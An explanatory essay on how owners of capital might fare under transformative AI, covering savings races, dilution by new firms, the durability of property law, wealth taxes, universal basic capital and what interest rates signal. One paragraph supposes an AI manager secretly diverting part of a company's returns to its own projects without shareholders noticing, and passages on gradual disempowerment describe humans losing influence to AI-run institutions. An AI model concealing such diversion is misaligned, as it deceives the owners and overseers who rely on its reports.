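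Saving more doesn't increase an owner's share of wealth if everyone else does the same. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca models households that compete for control of future AI labour, which they receive in proportion to their wealth. They all save far more than they otherwise would, but their shares stay the same.

Extreme savers haven't taken over the economy so far, partly because they die and their heirs spend or mismanage the money, or their foundations give it away. Patel thinks longer lives, or trusts that keep saving despite pressure to spend, could change this. Imas replied that rich people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration, and then buy things or build libraries. But a few exceptions would be enough for Patel's argument, because they would own most of the wealth in the long run.

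An owner who cares only about comfort can ignore these losses. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly take freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks the better reason to worry about inequality is that wealth buys power. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* adds that people judge their lives by comparison with others, so they may feel poor even amid abundance.

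### When the best assets are new ones

The table assumes that the owner holds assets whose value grows with the economy, but many people don't. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and most of a home's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. In an automated economy, the pasture might be useful for solar panels, but an old house outside Kansas City would be of little use.

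Owning shares may not be enough either. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, citing an argument by AI researcher Beren Millidge. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. But the fastest growth came in factories and railways. A newcomer could often start with a small loan, buy one factory or mine, and expand from its profits. Such businesses hardly needed landowners' money, so landowners had little chance to buy into them. Even British peers who switched to shares in time lost most of their relative position.

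An index fund, which holds a slice of every company on a list, solves this only if the list includes the companies that produce the growth. In a very fast transition, much of the growth could come from firms that did not exist a year earlier. Suppose newcomers gain 10% of all wealth each time the economy doubles, and existing owners keep the rest. After ten doublings, the original owners hold about 35% of the total, but they are about 360 times richer because the total has grown 1,024-fold.

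Managers can cause a similar loss, because they know far more about a business than its shareholders do. An AI running a company in an industry that no human understands would have an even larger advantage. If it secretly kept five percentage points of a 30% annual return for its own projects, shareholders would get 25%, and after 50 years their share would have fallen to 14% of its original size. They might never notice, because their dividends would have risen every year.

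It is less clear that AIs would be the ones to gain. The people who overtook the landowners could keep their wages and profits, but AIs can't own anything under today's law. Even if the law changed, competition between copies could leave an AI with nothing to save. Founders, human managers and large private investors might well benefit first.

Trammell thinks the worry about index funds is real but often exaggerated. Excluding tiny firms, privately held companies make up well under 20% of the value of American companies, and he predicted in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares before long. He thought AI might also make it easier for companies to meet the disclosure rules that now discourage them from listing.

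Imas compares two possible precedents for AI, electricity and social media. Most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and businesses that used it, so electricity companies did not become enormously powerful. Social media platforms kept much more of the benefit for themselves. If AI turns out like electricity, an ordinary index fund will capture most of the gains, because every surviving company will be using AI. The electricity outcome is more likely if free models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones.

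### Rules that have to last, and people who can defend them

Owners also need property law to last. Each doubling of the economy could threaten it by bringing new kinds of assets, new disputes and newly powerful parties. Suppose it has a 99% chance of surviving each doubling. At today's pace of one doubling every 25 years, it would have a 99.6% chance of lasting a decade. If output doubled every month, a decade would contain 120 doublings, and the chance would fall to about 30%. Physical limits would probably end such growth much sooner, but even after 40 doublings the chance would be only 67%.

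This calculation is right only if economic change is what threatens the law. If the threat comes from elections and wars, and these don't become more frequent as growth speeds up, fast growth helps owners, who can become very rich before anything goes wrong. The 99% figure is also hard to check against history. By Hanson's count, the industrial era has had about nine doublings. Rules with a 99% chance of surviving each doubling would last through all nine 91% of the time, and rules with a 95% chance would do so 63% of the time. A country whose property law has lasted since 1800 is therefore only weak evidence for choosing one figure over the other.

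In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect the rules to weaken. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state through ordinary incentives, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. The reader who cited Millidge, and who helped write that paper, says governments stay attentive to people because human officials do the state's thinking, humans staff its army and police, crowds can revolt, and voters can remove leaders. The reader expects all of these to weaken at about the same time as wages fall.

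Suppose an AI company wants a law that lets it buy out small shareholders at a price its own software calculates. Today, legislators would worry about losing votes and about strikes by angry workers. If the company paid most of the country's taxes and its software did most of the government's work, legislators would have more reason to worry about displeasing the company. The small shareholders would then lose their shares through due process, and the courts would enforce the new law.

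Trammell and Patel think people could keep some power without being useful. They compare it to exercise, which used to be a by-product of work and is now something people go to a gym for. They also think real power can come from the ability to destroy things, which may remain widespread. The commenter answered that biological weapons, the obvious example, endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have reason to control a population that could make them. The commenter's argument seems stronger. A better reason for hope is that rich countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly, though most of them can vote and have relatives who work.

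*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while human influence declines. But Carvalho describes a case in which people stop learning difficult skills because they can't compete with AI, and output shrinks instead of taking off. Owners would then lose purchasing power as well as influence.

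### What governments might take, and how they might share it

Even a friendly government could take most of an owner's gains. In the last row of the table, an owner pays half of a 30% return in tax while investors elsewhere pay nothing, and after 50 years the owner's share falls to 0.2% of what it was. With a 4% return, the same tax would leave 38% of the original share. A familiar tax rate therefore reduces an owner's share far more when growth is fast, though the owner in the table still becomes about 1,100 times richer.

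Trammell and Patel favour a steep worldwide tax on large fortunes, because they think almost nothing else would stop inequality from growing. They expect voters to accept the tax more easily once fortunes are no longer a reward for work. But it would be hard to collect, because investors can build their next factory in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A tax haven could even outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

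Landowners would be easier to tax, since they can't move their land. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that. Albrecht adds that as long as people still work, taxes on capital also lower workers' wages by leaving them with fewer machines to work with.

A government that wanted only to keep everyone comfortable would not need high taxes. World output is now roughly $100 trillion a year. If it grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax on it would raise $100 trillion a year, or about $12,500 for each of 8 billion people.

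*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for sharing this money by how much control they give people over the machines that generate it.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the machines' owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Only through elections |
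| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state holds | The state votes the shares for them |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down | Direct |

The last proposal is deliberately extreme. It would let people switch off machines, much as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike, but a device that can disable a power station is dangerous if misused.

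Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out shares instead of cash, which people could use to buy shares themselves. Some people would save too little, or trust that the payments will never stop. Small investors may also get worse returns than a national fund would. And widespread ownership may protect everyone, including those who would rather have had the cash, from a few very rich people. Imas worries that people who live on government payments depend on whoever wins the next election. But shares take time to produce returns, and the state might pick the wrong companies. He would probably combine several schemes, including some that could pay people immediately.

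How the state gets the shares it hands out matters to existing owners. Shareholders are paid in full if the state taxes spending and buys the shares at the market price, but if it takes them from one famous AI company, that company's investors bear the whole cost. Trammell prefers taxing spending and buying the shares.

### People who own nothing

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. High returns on investment would not help them, whereas someone who invested $1,000 at 30% a year would have about $190,000 after 20 years. If wages disappeared, people without savings would need state support. Mowshowitz calls that support a kind of charity once they have no power to demand it.

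Their position would be worse in poor countries, most of which have no large AI company to tax. These countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines for their underused workers, which will stop working as a strategy when machines no longer need workers. Trammell suggests that their governments start investing in the world's AI supply chain now, or help citizens do the same. Even a small stake could grow a great deal. But these countries have little to invest, and a fund that holds only large listed companies might miss the best investments.

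On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson has proposed a way for workers to insure themselves against mass job loss. The insurance covers a defined event, such as the proportion of adults in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A bank splits a share in a global investment fund into two tickets. One becomes the share if the event happens by the date, and the other does if it doesn't. Together they are always worth one share, so the bank takes no risk. If the fund share costs $100 and traders put the chance of the event at 5%, the first ticket costs about $5. A worker who spends $100 on 20 of these tickets gets 20 fund shares if the event happens. Anyone could also use the ticket's price to track how likely traders think the event is.

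Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that would replace only one year's pay. To replace the wage permanently, a worker would need $600,000 in a fund that earned 5% a year, and insurance for that amount would cost about $6,000 a year. If the fund earned 30% a year after the event, $100,000 would be enough, and the insurance would cost about $1,000 a year. The definition of what triggers a payment also needs to change, because the labour force includes people who are looking for jobs, so mass unemployment would not trigger a payment until most of them stopped looking.

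Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment wrecked their society. Hanson answered that the damage would shrink as more people were insured. Hanson says he has not yet persuaded anyone to set up the scheme.

### What interest rates and share prices suggest

If investors expected a transition soon, interest rates should be higher. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die by then have even less, so borrowers would have to offer more interest in either case. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

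Other effects can hide this signal. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Blockworks describes two papers by Maresca with opposite results. In the first, the race to own future AI labour drives interest rates up. In the second, the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Low rates could therefore mean that investors expect either nothing unusual or very fast growth.

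There may be no single interest rate to look at. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to Chow and colleagues' argument on the grounds that economic growth is not a single thing. In Patel's conversation, Trammell gives the example of a robot that can build enough others to make 100 by next year, so that the interest rate measured in robots is about 10,000%. But if the price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, falls by 99% over the same year, the 100 robots buy exactly as many tickets as the first one did, and the interest rate measured in ballet tickets is zero.

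Share prices are no easier to interpret, because they can fall whether owners' expected dividends rise or shrink. Suppose a share will pay a $3 dividend next year, investors expect dividends to grow by 2% a year forever, and they want a 5% return. The share is worth $100, which is $3 divided by the 3-point gap between the two rates. If AI raises expected growth to 12% and the return investors want to 17%, the gap widens to 5 points and the share is worth only $60, although its owner can expect far higher dividends. The price would also fall to $60 if neither rate changed but investors became convinced that the government would take 40% of every dividend.
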